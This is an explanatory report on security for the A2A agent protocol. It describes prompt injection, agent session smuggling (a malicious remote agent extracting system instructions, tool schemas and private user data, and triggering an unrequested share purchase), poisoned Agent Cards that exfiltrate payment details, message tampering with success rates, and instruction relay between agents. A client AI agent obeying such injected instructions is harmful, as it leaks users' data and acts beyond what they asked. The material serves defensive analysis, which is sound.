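# Securing communication between AI agents and detecting hijacked sessions

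## How AI agents communicate and what a session is

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information, chooses a next step and acts, until it reaches a goal. *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as autonomous software that perceives its surroundings through inputs, such as a user's question, and acts on them through outputs, such as a message or a call to another program. In newer agents, a large language model chooses each step. The model cannot act by itself, so it writes a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The surrounding program then runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step.

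An agent delegates a task when another agent has something it lacks, such as a specialised tool, a body of data or access to another company's systems. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a typical pair of agents for its experiments. A financial assistant manages a user's portfolio and can buy shares, and a research assistant gathers market news. The user talks only to the financial assistant, which passes questions about the news to the research assistant. The financial assistant is the client agent because it starts the exchange and hands over a task. The research assistant is the remote agent, and another organisation may well run it.

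According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), engineers in supply chain and financial services used to write custom code for each pair of agents they connected. Agent2Agent (A2A) replaces that code with one open set of rules for how agents find each other, authenticate and delegate tasks. But a malicious or compromised agent can also connect through A2A, authenticate correctly and follow the protocol while sending text that steers a language model with access to someone's money. Defenders can tighten the protocol, filter messages or compare each exchange with normal behaviour, and all three require knowing what an ordinary exchange looks like.

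### One request, from discovery to termination

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) divides an A2A interaction into six stages. The researchers defined the stages themselves but took the rules within them from the protocol's specification, extracting 929 statements and condensing them into a model of 37 states and 76 transitions.

**Discovery.** The financial assistant fetches the research assistant's Agent Card, a machine-readable document that normally sits at a fixed path on the agent's web domain. The card lists the agent's name, its skills with sample requests, the addresses where it accepts messages and the login methods it supports. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), explains that a client agent choosing among several partners reads the skills list to decide where to send work. The remote agent's operator writes the card, and a digital signature is optional.

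**Authentication.** The client logs in using a method listed in the card: an OAuth 2.0 token, an API key, or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. The credentials are sent with the connection, outside the message text, and identify the client only to the agent it connects to directly. If the research assistant passes part of the job to a data vendor's agent, the vendor authenticates the research assistant but receives no proof of who made the original request.

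**Initiation.** The financial assistant sends a message asking for a briefing on AI market news. The research assistant can either answer immediately with a single message, which ends the exchange, or open a task, which is a unit of work with its own identifier, state and history. A request for a headline doesn't need a task, but a briefing that takes ten minutes to prepare probably does.

When execution begins, the task moves from "submitted" to "working". The client can check its status at intervals, keep a connection open to receive streamed updates, or register an address where the remote agent posts notifications. By default, the client's first call waits until the task finishes or pauses.

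**Interruption.** The remote agent may pause the task because it needs more input or an authorisation. For example, the research assistant might ask the financial assistant which sectors the briefing should cover. The financial assistant's language model writes a reply and sends it back under the same task identifier, usually without the user seeing the exchange. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the loop between execution and interruption can repeat without limit. Because clarifying questions are routine, they are a good way to hide agent session smuggling, in which a remote agent inserts extra instructions between the request and the final reply.

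The second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) sets out tighter rules for authorisation pauses. Credentials should reach the requesting agent over a separate channel, because every agent in a delegation chain can read whatever passes through the chain. The pause itself grants no permission, and an agent must not assume that a credential it received during one pause covers later messages.

**Termination.** The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. A completed task normally delivers one or more outputs, which the protocol calls artifacts. Here the artifact is the briefing. Sending another message to a finished task produces an error.

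Throughout these stages, the client sees the card, the identifiers, the task's states, the messages and the outputs, but not the remote agent's model, memory, tools or plan. A2A's designers chose this arrangement, which they call opaque execution, so that companies could cooperate without exposing their internal workings. As a result, the financial assistant cannot tell whether its partner consulted ten news services or invented the briefing, or whether it forwarded the question to someone else. A defender on the client's side can use only the data exchanged between the agents and the client agent's subsequent actions as evidence.

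### The context identifier and the session

A conversation can continue after the task that began it has ended. If the user returns the next morning and asks how the picture has changed, the financial assistant can open a second task and attach the previous day's context identifier (contextId in the protocol). The research assistant can then look up the earlier exchange and work out what "the picture" refers to.

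The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets the rules for context identifiers, using "must" for duties, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. If a first message arrives without a context identifier, the remote agent may create one, which it must then return to the client. The client may include it in later messages, with or without a task identifier. The remote agent may use it to store conversation history and feed that history to its model, so new tasks can inherit context from earlier ones.

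A session is a series of messages between two agents that share remembered context. It may include one or more tasks, and it can outlast the network connection or login token with which it began. The specification does not say when a session must end. An agent may expire old contexts and should document its policy if it does, so the operator determines how long earlier messages remain part of the context. The specification also does not tie the identifier to a particular owner, which has security consequences.

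The client agent's program typically also keeps the remote agent's earlier replies in its own model's input, and the identifier does not control that copy. An instruction that arrived in the third message can still affect a tool call made after the tenth, even if the remote agent has by then deleted the context on its side. Anyone reconstructing an incident needs the client's record as well as the list of A2A tasks.

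Some A2A exchanges involve no session in this sense. According to the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, an agent can answer a self-contained request without keeping any state afterwards.

### How A2A differs from MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Without a shared standard, ten applications that each need twenty tools would require 200 separate connectors (10 × 20). MCP reduces this to 30 implementations (10 + 20), because each application and each tool implements the protocol once. MCP and A2A work together. The financial assistant might read a portfolio database through MCP and ask the research assistant for news through A2A. The research assistant might then use MCP to query a news feed, out of the financial assistant's view.

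Unit 42 observed that MCP servers generally handle isolated calls without keeping a history or using a language model of their own, whereas an A2A agent can remember earlier turns and adapt to them. This distinction holds up better than the one Lotfi and colleagues draw, which is mainly about trust. They describe MCP servers as subordinate tool providers under the full control of the host application, and A2A remote agents as autonomous peers. This overstates the contrast a little. The host decides when to call a tool, but an outside party may operate it, and Unit 42 lists attacks that apply to both protocols, including a trusted server that turns malicious after integration and a tool description that carries hidden instructions.

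The current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, makes part of that observation part of the standard. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes the change as a move to a stateless core. The Model Context Protocol's changelog for the release (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions and the opening handshake. Every request now carries its own version and capability information. A server can still keep state between calls by issuing an explicit handle, which the client passes back as an ordinary tool argument. The handle will therefore appear in any log that records tool arguments.

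A2A has kept its contexts. Google launched the protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM's rival Agent Communication Protocol merged into it in August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, was frozen on 12 March 2026 and was still current as of Ghumare's guide of 1 September. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP.

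Their adoption is harder to compare. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the Agentic AI Foundation gave the same figure in August. This figure measures backing, not traffic. The foundation also reports that Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant to the agents inside apps, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it on their cloud platforms. Anthropic reports over 400 million monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, four times the level at the start of the year. Automated software builds inflate such download counts, and all of these numbers come from organisations with a stake in the protocols.

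### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a language model receives as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a market briefing might contain an instruction to any model that reads it. If a financial assistant reads the briefing and follows that instruction, the injection has succeeded without anyone cracking a password or exploiting a software bug.

The weakness comes from how language models take in text. A model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the remote agent's reply as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Markers show where each part begins, and models are trained to give the developer's and the user's words priority over text from tools or other agents. This priority is a learned tendency, and nothing in the computation stops a sentence in the briefing from affecting the model's next action. The briefing also has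 to affect the model somehow to be useful.

Databases once had a similar problem, which parameterised queries solved by sending the command and the user's values separately, so the database engine never interprets a value as a command. Ordinary language models don't separate instructions from data in this way. Further training can make injections succeed less often, but it can't guarantee that the next one will fail.

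Delegation makes the problem worse, because a remote agent has legitimate reasons to give instructions. For example, the financial assistant should obey the request "Tell me which sectors to cover." A rule against obeying remote agents would disable the whole interruption stage. The client instead has to judge whether each request serves the task the user set, which is much harder to write as a rule.

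### Securing the channel and securing the content

Channel security and content security are easy to confuse. Channel security establishes who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. It includes encryption, login tokens and signatures. Content security concerns what the message makes its reader do.

Under version 1.0, an operator signs an Agent Card by converting it to a standard form and computing a signature over the result with a private key. The client repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if any signed field has changed. Ghumare recommends this check above any other single measure, but adds that it proves only the card's integrity. The client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work. The card's descriptions also enter the client model's input, so they can carry injected instructions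 even when the signature is valid.

Unit 42 notes that signed cards prevent impersonation but do not stop someone from subverting an agent that the client already trusts. Lotfi and colleagues base their whole analysis on this case, assuming an adversary that has valid credentials, follows every required and recommended rule, and turns on every optional safeguard. They still report eleven vulnerabilities in the specification.

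Judging the content of messages still requires channel security, because a record of how the research assistant normally behaves is of little use if a stranger can send messages under its name.

### Counting a detector's hits and mistakes

Judging content usually means running a detector, a program that flags suspicious sessions. Suppose a team tests one on 100 recorded sessions, 20 of which contain an attack:

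| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked sessions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 8 | 72 | 80 |

Recall is the share of attacked sessions that the detector flags, here 15 of 20 (75%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 8 of 80 (10%). Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, here 15 of 23 (about 65%). Precision drops steeply when attacks are rarer than the one in five sessions assumed in this example. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R), which gives about 0.70 here and is high only when both are high.

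Lotfi and colleagues report 73.3% precision and an F1 of 84.6% for their tool, which searches a specification for flaws. These figures imply a recall of 100% and are consistent with the tool reporting 15 flaws, of which experts confirmed 11. Perfect recall here means only that the tool missed nothing on the experts' list, which can't include flaws that nobody has found yet.

Many detectors produce a score, and the team chooses the threshold for an alert. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures such a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random attacked session scores above a random harmless one. If two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the attacked session scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A higher AUROC is a reason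 to prefer one detector over another, but a team deciding whether to switch one on needs the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold it will use.

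## How a valid session is hijacked

On the web, hijacking a session usually means stealing the token that keeps a user logged in. An attacker who controls a remote agent doesn't need to steal anything, because the client agent opens the session itself and sends it a task. In October 2025, Unit 42 described how the remote agent can misuse that session and named the technique agent session smuggling.

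The technique depends on trust between agents, meaning that a program passes a partner's message to its language model without checking whether the request fits the task. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, notes that an agent receiving a task over A2A treats it as legitimate. Han studied malicious tasks sent in the opposite direction, from a client agent to a remote agent, but one finding applies to both directions. The language model recognised attacks markedly more often when the receiving program labelled incoming content as untrusted. Developers can therefore reduce some of the misplaced trust by changing how they present a partner's message to the model.

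### The extra turns between request and reply

Agent session smuggling has three steps. First, the client agent sends an ordinary request, such as the financial assistant's request for a briefing on AI market news. Second, while the task is open, the remote agent sends further messages that look like part of the work but carry instructions the user never gave, and the client agent's model answers or acts on them. Third, the remote agent answers the original request.

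Unit 42 reports no vulnerability in A2A itself. The same attack could work over any protocol in which agents remember a conversation and trust their partners by default. The risk is higher when agents from different organisations work together than when one administrator controls every agent.

When an agent remembers earlier messages, an attacker can split a harmful instruction across several of them, with later questions building on earlier answers. Another client that obtains the context identifier may also be able to add text to the remembered conversation (cross-client context injection).

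A conversation with many turns gives the attacker more than one attempt. If the financial assistant declines to describe its tools, the research assistant can ask again and give a different reason. Unit 42 cites work by Nathaniel Li and colleagues, who found that language models' defences are much weaker against multi-turn attacks than against single-turn ones. The attackers in that study were people trying to get forbidden answers from chat models, so the result supports the general point but doesn't measure attacks between agents.

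A malicious remote agent with its own language model can also adapt its attack by writing each message after reading the client's last reply, whereas a malicious web page contains the same text for every reader. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) lists a study in which adaptive prompt injections succeeded at least half the time against existing defences. Those attackers adapted their text to a known defence rather than to a live conversation, which is harder to test. The models are also now more than a year old.

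Finally, the user usually sees only the finished briefing. Unit 42's developer interface displayed all internal exchanges, but a normal chat product would probably hide them. Delivering a good briefing therefore helps conceal the attack, because a missing one might lead the user to investigate.

### Two demonstrations and their logs

Unit 42 built both demonstrations around the same pair of agents, with the research assistant as the attacker.

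In the first demonstration, the research assistant tried to extract information. The user asked the financial assistant for an investment portfolio and profile, and then for the news briefing, so the conversation already contained private financial data when the financial assistant contacted the research assistant. The research assistant asked harmless-looking clarifying questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its system instructions, its list of tools, their schemas (the formal descriptions of the arguments each tool accepts) and the user's earlier conversation.

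The financial assistant's activity log contains the whole exchange. Row 10 is the original query to the research assistant, and row 28 is the final result. The 17 rows between them alternate between function calls and function responses, which is how this log records messages between the two agents. An ordinary briefing might need a question or two about scope, but these messages move from market news to the financial assistant's own configuration. The research assistant's log shows that the data arrived, though a defender at the client's company would not normally have access to it.

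In the second demonstration, the research assistant received a valid request for news, then sent what it presented as additional processing requirements. In response, the financial assistant called its share-buying tool and bought ten shares that the user had not asked for. In the log, row 7 is the request, rows 8 to 11 contain the extra actions, including the purchase, and row 12 is the legitimate news summary.

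This attack required knowing which tools the financial assistant had. Unit 42 assumed the attacker had learned this from public information or from a leak like the one in the first demonstration. Besides being harmful in itself, a leak of tool schemas can therefore help an attacker prepare a later attack, so a defender who finds one should check what the client agent did afterwards.

The attacks in the two logs need different checks. Counting turns would probably flag the leak, because that conversation was so long, but might miss the purchase, which took four rows of the log. A check on sensitive tools would catch the purchase but not the leak, because the financial assistant disclosed everything in ordinary messages to a partner it was allowed to contact. Unit 42 recommends comparing each remote instruction with the user's original request (context grounding) and asking a person to confirm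 sensitive actions through a separate channel.

The demonstrations show that the attack can work, but not how often, because Unit 42 published no success rates. Unit 42 had not observed the attack in the wild, but still called the risk realistic because an attacker only has to persuade a client agent to connect to a malicious partner. Its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that detect prompt injection and data leaks, and the article lists them. This commercial interest is a reason for caution about the size of the threat, but it doesn't weaken the evidence in the logs.

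### An instruction in the Agent Card

A client agent may read a harmful instruction before any session begins, whereas smuggled instructions arrive during one. *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026 by the network-testing company Keysight, describes an attack that starts with an instruction in an Agent Card's description.

Keysight simulated a hotel booking. The client agent could fetch web pages, send data to web addresses, run Python code, list its own tools and delegate tasks. The attack had five steps:

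1. The client agent downloaded and stored the Agent Cards of all its possible partners, including the poisoned one. No user had asked for anything yet.
2. A user requested a hotel room and supplied a name, a destination, travel dates and payment card details.
3. The client agent's program built a prompt containing the user's request, every stored Agent Card and the available tools, and asked the language model for a plan.
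4. The model's plan began by sending the complete booking data to an address that the attacker controlled. The normal delegation to the hotel agent came after that.
5. The client agent's program carried out the plan in that order.

The payment details had left the system before the client agent delegated the task, so a monitor that starts recording with the first message of an A2A session would miss both the instruction and the theft. Keysight's network captures from each stage contain the stored agent card, the prompt, the model's plan and the outgoing data. A defender investigating this attack needs the same records, especially the version of the agent card that the model read.

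Each action in the plan was valid on its own. The client agent had permission to send web requests, and the model wrote the tool call in the correct form. The transfer was suspicious because it went to a destination outside the booking process and came before the delegation. Because the prompt included every stored card, a poisoned card might also affect requests that the client agent sends to other partners, although Keysight didn't test this.

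Neither Keysight nor Unit 42 reported a success rate, Keysight for its simulation or Unit 42 for its demonstrations. Keysight also sells CyPerf, a test product that includes this attack.

Poisoned descriptions occur outside simulations, at least in tools for MCP. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, the security company Ox Security examined 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. It found prompt injection or tool poisoning, meaning harmful instructions in a tool's description, in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. That figure can't be used to estimate the share among all MCP servers, and Ox Security did not examine Agent Cards. It also found that in 82% of cases, the first version it observed was already malicious. This may matter more to a defender, because a system that raises an alert only when a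 description changes would have had no clean version to compare with.

### Messages altered in transit

An attacker can also change the messages between two agents without tampering with either agent. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this Agent-in-the-Middle and reports a large set of success rates, which Unit 42 and Keysight do not.

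The attacker can read and alter only the messages going to one victim agent, and cannot change any agent, tool or database. The attacker knows the group's task but not how the group is organised or which models it uses. A separate language model reads each intercepted message, evaluates how well its previous instruction worked and writes a new one for the victim. The victim then passes the effects on to the rest of the group.

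He and colleagues built groups of agents with the AutoGen and Camel software frameworks, using OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. They arranged the agents in four ways: a chain of three, a tree in which pairs of agents report to two parents, a fully connected group of three, and a group of four with random connections. The agents answered biology and physics questions from a standard multiple-choice test or solved programming problems.

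The attacker aimed either to force a specific change or to make the group refuse to help. The specific change was either shifting the letter of each multiple-choice answer or inserting into the code a function that scanned the names of a user's files. The ranges below cover both frameworks and both sets of questions or programming problems.

| Arrangement of agents | Altered test answers | Inserted code | Forced refusals |
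|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 77.4–93.1% | 95.2–98.5% | 84.5–99.3% |
| Tree | 40.7–52.3% | 90.4–94.7% | 69.5–93.7% |
| Fully connected | 43.9–72.6% | 92.4–96.3% | 74.8–97.1% |
| Random | 40.8–61.2% | 73.1–82.6% | 63.8–96.3% |

Chains did worst overall, probably because each agent receives messages only from the one before it and has no other source to compare them with. In the other arrangements, honest agents could challenge a changed answer. They were less likely to challenge the extra function, perhaps because the program still solved the original problem. The paper's tables conflict on several results, including the Camel figures for the tree and the fully connected group, which are swapped between tables, so the ranking of those two arrangements is uncertain.

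The attacker's success also depended heavily on the victim's position. In a fully connected AutoGen group answering biology questions, the attacker altered the final answer 43.9% of the time by intercepting messages to the second agent to speak. Intercepting messages to the third agent, which spoke last, raised this to 95.3%. Messages close to the final decision should therefore get the most protection.

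He and colleagues also attacked two ready-made systems for writing software. Their attack succeeded between 75.7% and 100% of the time against MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain. Its success against ChatDev depended on the victim's role. It never worked through the chief executive and chief product officer agents, but it worked between 45.4% and 69.3% of the time through the chief technology officer and programmer agents. ChatDev specifies a goal and an expected output for each phase, and He and colleagues think these restrictions protected it. The roles that resisted the attack also took no direct part in writing code, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the restrictions from that of the role.

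A success rate also doesn't show why an attack failed. Han distinguishes attacks that fail because the language model refuses, because it stops partway, or because the surrounding program blocks the action after the model complies. Each points to a different repair. The 0% success rate for two of ChatDev's roles doesn't show whether the model recognised the altered messages or had no opportunity to act on them.

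These figures describe GPT-4o in research frameworks, and newer models may do better or worse. The attack also depends on being able to change messages in transit. Encryption between two A2A agents should stop an outsider on the network from doing this, but anyone who controls a relay or gateway that decrypts and forwards traffic still can. Unlike a smuggled instruction, an altered message leaves two honest agents with different records of the same message.

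### An instruction passed between trusted agents

In the last route, an agent reads an outsider's instruction in a document or other content and passes it to another agent as an ordinary task, so neither the channel nor the final sender needs to be malicious. The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* explains that this can work because the second agent trusts an internal partner and may carry out a command that it would have refused from the attacker directly.

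The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls the pattern "protocol pivoting" when it crosses from one protocol to another. His own account appeared in June 2026 in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires on 3 December 2026. Individuals can submit these working documents to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and publication does not imply approval.

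Syed describes an attack in four steps. First, an agent reads content through MCP that contains an injected instruction. The instruction causes the agent to use an MCP tool on an internal service. The agent then delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the task as much as it trusts the sender. Finally, the second agent interacts with an external service under the first agent's identity. At each step, a check on the immediate sender succeeds, but the original author of the instruction is no longer visible.

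The October 2026 French press report *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* says that Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government had acknowledged MCP-related vulnerabilities in their systems over the previous five months. It says that in each case an attacker could make one agent pass malicious instructions to others.

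The public record supports only part of this account. The most serious case was a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, rated 8 out of 10 for severity. According to *CVE-2026-14540*, an entry in the security company Rapid7's vulnerability database, the toolbox followed web redirects without checking where they led, so an attacker or a malicious prompt could make it send requests to internal addresses. Google fixed the flaw by restricting the addresses the toolbox accepts. The entry shows what an injected instruction could do through one tool, but it does not document one agent passing an instruction to another.

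Syed's draft gives no success rate for protocol pivoting and calls the pattern an area for further analysis. Syed tested his scanning tool on programs built to contain known flaws and left validation on production systems for later. Defenders can therefore treat relay as a plausible attack route with confirmed weaknesses, but they have no measurement of how often a complete attack succeeds.

Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, considers this a form of prompt injection rather than a new class of attack. The attack does begin with prompt injection, but the change of sender matters in practice because a filter that inspects messages from external senders may not inspect messages from internal ones. Kim and colleagues, whose work Han summarises, also showed that an external agent can induce an internal MCP tool to perform a sensitive operation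 without breaking a protocol rule or gaining extra permissions.

### Visible traces

Relay is probably the hardest of these attacks to detect from a single agent's records. Infobae's *El nuevo peligro de la IA* (2026) points out that each agent may work exactly as designed when one receives an instruction, the next interprets it as a task and a third performs an action it is permitted to perform. Investigators may find nothing wrong until they combine the agents' records and trace the instruction back to its source.

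Identity checks reveal little in the other cases either, because the malicious partner has a valid login or an honest agent appears to be the sender. The useful evidence is usually what an agent received, how long the exchange lasted or what the agent did next. The table's entries for smuggling and card poisoning come from the published demonstrations. Those for altered messages and relay are partly inferred from how the attacks work, because He and colleagues measured whether attacks succeeded, not what traces they left, and Syed published no attack log.

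| Attack | Identity | Message text | Number of turns | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session smuggling: data leak | Valid login | Questions move from the news to the client's instructions, tools and history; replies contain private data | High: 17 log rows between request and result | Repeated calls to the remote agent; no sensitive tool needed |
| Session smuggling: share purchase | Valid login | Extra requirements unrelated to the request for news | Low: four log rows between request and result | Unrequested purchase of ten shares before the reply |
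| Poisoned Agent Card | Valid login; any card signature can also be valid | Instruction in the stored card; later A2A messages can look normal | No extra turns needed | Booking data goes to an unrelated address before delegation |
| Agent-in-the-Middle | Apparent sender is genuine; a signature covering the message would fail | Received text differs from sent text, which only a comparison of both records reveals | No extra turns needed | None needed; the change may appear only in the answer or code |
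| Instruction relay | Valid at every step, but the original author is missing | Looks like an ordinary task from a colleague | Can be normal for each pair of agents | Permitted tool acts on an unusual target, such as an internal address |

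## Closing the gaps in identity, ownership and delegation

A defender can stop some attacks on agent sessions with a fixed check, such as refusing any message that carries another client's context identifier. The check doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, so it can't fail because a model misread the message. It therefore makes sense to add checks on identity, ownership and delegation before building a detector for hijacked sessions.

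In September 2026, Lotfi and colleagues published the most detailed list of what A2A leaves open in identity, ownership and delegation. Habler, Huang and colleagues had already analysed A2A's security in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025), using the MAESTRO threat-modelling framework but no formal model of the protocol's rules.

### How the researchers searched the specification

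A state machine lists the conditions an exchange can be in and the events that move it from one to another. In A2A, for example, a request for more input moves a task from "working" to "input required". A2ABreak, a tool by Lotfi and colleagues, uses Anthropic's Claude models to build a state machine from the text of A2A version 1.0.0.

The tool read the specification twice, once to collect definitions, such as data fields and task states, and once to collect sentences containing words such as "must", "should" or "may". Of the resulting 929 statements, only 283 described a change of state. The tool then built a state machine for each of the protocol's six stages, joined the machines and merged duplicates, which reduced 245 transitions to 76. Finally, it searched the joined 37-state machine for weaknesses, such as a sensitive transition with no permission check.

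A weakness counted as a vulnerability only if a fully compliant party could follow the attack's path through the state machine, the attack defeated a security goal stated in the specification, and no rule in the specification, even an optional one, could prevent the attack. The attacker could be a client agent, a remote agent or an intermediary between two others.

Five searches produced 17 candidate attacks, and an automated check rejected one. Three of the researchers then reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented them. For comparison, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find attacks from the specification without the state machine. It proposed nine in two runs, and all failed the same checks.

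The tool's designers did the reviewing themselves, and they analysed written rules without attacking any running agents. The list may also be incomplete, because the tool's model of A2A could lack some transitions. On 14 other protocols with known state machines, the tool recovered 210 of 297 transitions.

### A context identifier without an owner

A2A makes the client that creates a task its owner, but it assigns no owner to a context identifier. Lotfi and colleagues call the attack this allows cross-client context injection.

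Suppose two companies' financial assistants, A and B, are clients of the same research assistant. A discusses a planned portfolio change with it at length. B then logs in with its own valid credentials and sends a message with A's context identifier and no task identifier. The A2A Protocol specification allows a client to start a new task in an existing context this way. Agents must reject a message whose task and context identifiers don't match, but B's message has no task identifier to compare. The research assistant's model then answers B with A's conversation in its input. B can learn A's plans from the answer, and B's message stays in the history, where it can distort later answers to A.

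The rules that protect tasks don't prevent this. If B asked to list all tasks in A's context, the research assistant would have to omit any that B wasn't allowed to see. B's new message instead reaches the same information through the model's memory. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), the specification requires an authorisation check on every A2A operation. But a server could satisfy that rule by checking that B is allowed to send messages, without checking whose conversation B is joining. Lotfi and colleagues read the rule more narrowly, as covering only operations on tasks.

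B has to know A's identifier. In March 2026, the developer amit-raut reported the same gap in A2A's Python development kit in *fix(security): SSRF via AgentCard URL and context ID Injection*, and later named logs as one place where an attacker might find an identifier. Long random identifiers prevent guessing but not leaks. Good monitoring can add to the problem by putting identifiers in more places. Ghumare's advice to label trace data with the context identifier is sound, but operators who follow it can't also use the identifier as a password.

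To close the gap, Lotfi and colleagues want the specification to require a record of who created each context. Before reading anything from a context, a server would have to reject any client that was neither its creator nor authorised by its creator. They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for checking logical models. The attack was possible in their model of A2A's existing rules, but not after they added the ownership rule.

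An operator can add this check today, but three details can undermine it:

- **Storage.** Code proposed by amit-raut recorded the first client to use each context and rejected all others. Google's automated code reviewer pointed out that the record existed only in memory, so after a restart another client could claim the context.
- **Error messages.** A server that refuses identifiers with an owner but accepts unknown ones reveals which identifiers are in use. It can avoid this by accepting only identifiers it issued itself, which the specification permits, and returning the same error for all others.
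- **Shared logins.** If a financial assistant uses one login for all its users, the research assistant sees a single client. A check on the client then can't keep one user out of another user's conversation.

Recent versions of A2A's Java development kit address the equivalent problems for tasks. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released* (2026) announced support for version 1.1.0 of the kit, which can authorise access to tasks user by user. Version 1.2.0 also checks for read permission when it looks up a task that a message refers to, according to Quarkus' *A2A Java SDK 1.2.0.Final released*. Operators using either version still need a separate check for contexts.

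Operators can also limit where a leaked identifier works. In MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks*, each broker (an agent that passes work to others) generates its own context identifier for the requests it receives, so an identifier stolen at one step should not work at the next.

### Identity lost along a chain of agents

A data vendor's agent can't verify who made a request that reaches it through the research assistant. Lotfi and colleagues show how an attacker in the middle of such a chain could exploit this to collect credentials.

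Suppose the vendor's agent needs access to the user's account at a paid news archive. It pauses the task and asks for authorisation. The request travels back through the research assistant, which the attacker controls, to the financial assistant and then to the user. A2A attaches no record of which agent asked, how many agents the request passed through or whom they were acting for. The request appears to the user to come from the financial assistant. The archive's login service has no such record either, so it can't check whether the request makes sense.

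If the user agrees, the research assistant may be able to keep the credential and reuse it later. Sending credentials over a separate channel, as Ghumare recommends, keeps them away from intermediaries only if the sender knows where to deliver them. A2A doesn't identify the agent that first asked for them, so a compromised intermediary can pose as that agent.

Engineers have met the same limitation in ordinary use. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes an assistant at the cloud data company Eon that sends questions to specialist agents, three of which it reaches over A2A. The protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check the answer. Despite these gaps, Schifter would choose A2A again.

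Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the original user and every agent in the chain. Developers could build it with an existing standard, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange. Before contacting the research assistant, the financial assistant would exchange the user's token for a new one that allows it to request news on that user's behalf. The research assistant would do the same before contacting the vendor. Every authorisation request would have to include this record of the user and agents. In a second formal model, written in TLA+, the loss of identity occurred under A2A's current rules but not after the researchers added the record.

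This repair is harder for one company to make alone than an ownership check. A company can issue such tokens to its own agents, but an outside partner must also accept and verify them, which is why Lotfi and colleagues want the rule in the protocol. AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure, is working on the case where organisations share no central identity issuer. Until partners agree on a method, a team can put the user's name in A2A's free-form metadata to help with debugging, but it shouldn't use an unsigned name there to decide access, because any intermediary could change it.

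### Skills that nobody has checked

A2A does not test whether an agent has the skills its operator lists in the Agent Card. A malicious operator can therefore advertise an agent for tax advice, wait for client agents to choose it, and receive tax records with the first task. The agent can keep the data and return invented advice. No error occurs because the agent has followed every A2A rule. Other agents may then build on the invented advice.

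A signature on the card shows who published the claims, but not whether they are true. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that a third party should test agents and sign a statement about each skill, naming the skill, the agent, the agent's key and a validity period. A client would have to check this statement before delegating a sensitive task, using the tester's key from its own list of trusted keys.

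Someone would have to run that testing service, and Ghumare notes that A2A does not yet have even a standard registry of agents. The statement would also describe a past test and, as Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, wouldn't guarantee what the agent does later. If an attacker took over an honest tax agent, its statement would stay valid until it expired or someone withdrew it. For now, an operator can keep a short list of approved partners for each kind of sensitive task instead of letting the client's model choose freely from the cards it finds.

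### The other eight findings

Lotfi and colleagues explain only the three findings above in their paper. They list the other eight by stage, type of threat, impact and section of the specification, and their public repository has the full analysis records. The "Threatens" column below follows their list. The meanings are inferences from the findings' names and sections, and the safeguards come from ordinary engineering practice, not from the paper.

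| Finding | Probable meaning | Threatens | Local safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| JWS key trust model gap | A valid card signature may come from a key that the client has no reason to trust | Confidentiality | Accept keys only from a list set in advance |
| SSE post-revocation leakage | A client that has lost access keeps receiving updates on an open stream | Confidentiality | Recheck access during the stream |
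| Artifact chunk integrity gap | An output sent in pieces can arrive altered or incomplete | Integrity | Verify a checksum of the whole output |
| Concurrent access TOCTOU | A task changes between the permission check and the action | Integrity, confidentiality | Check and act in one indivisible step |
| Unverified webhook URL | The remote agent sends notifications to an address that the client may not own | Availability, confidentiality | Confirm ownership and block internal addresses |
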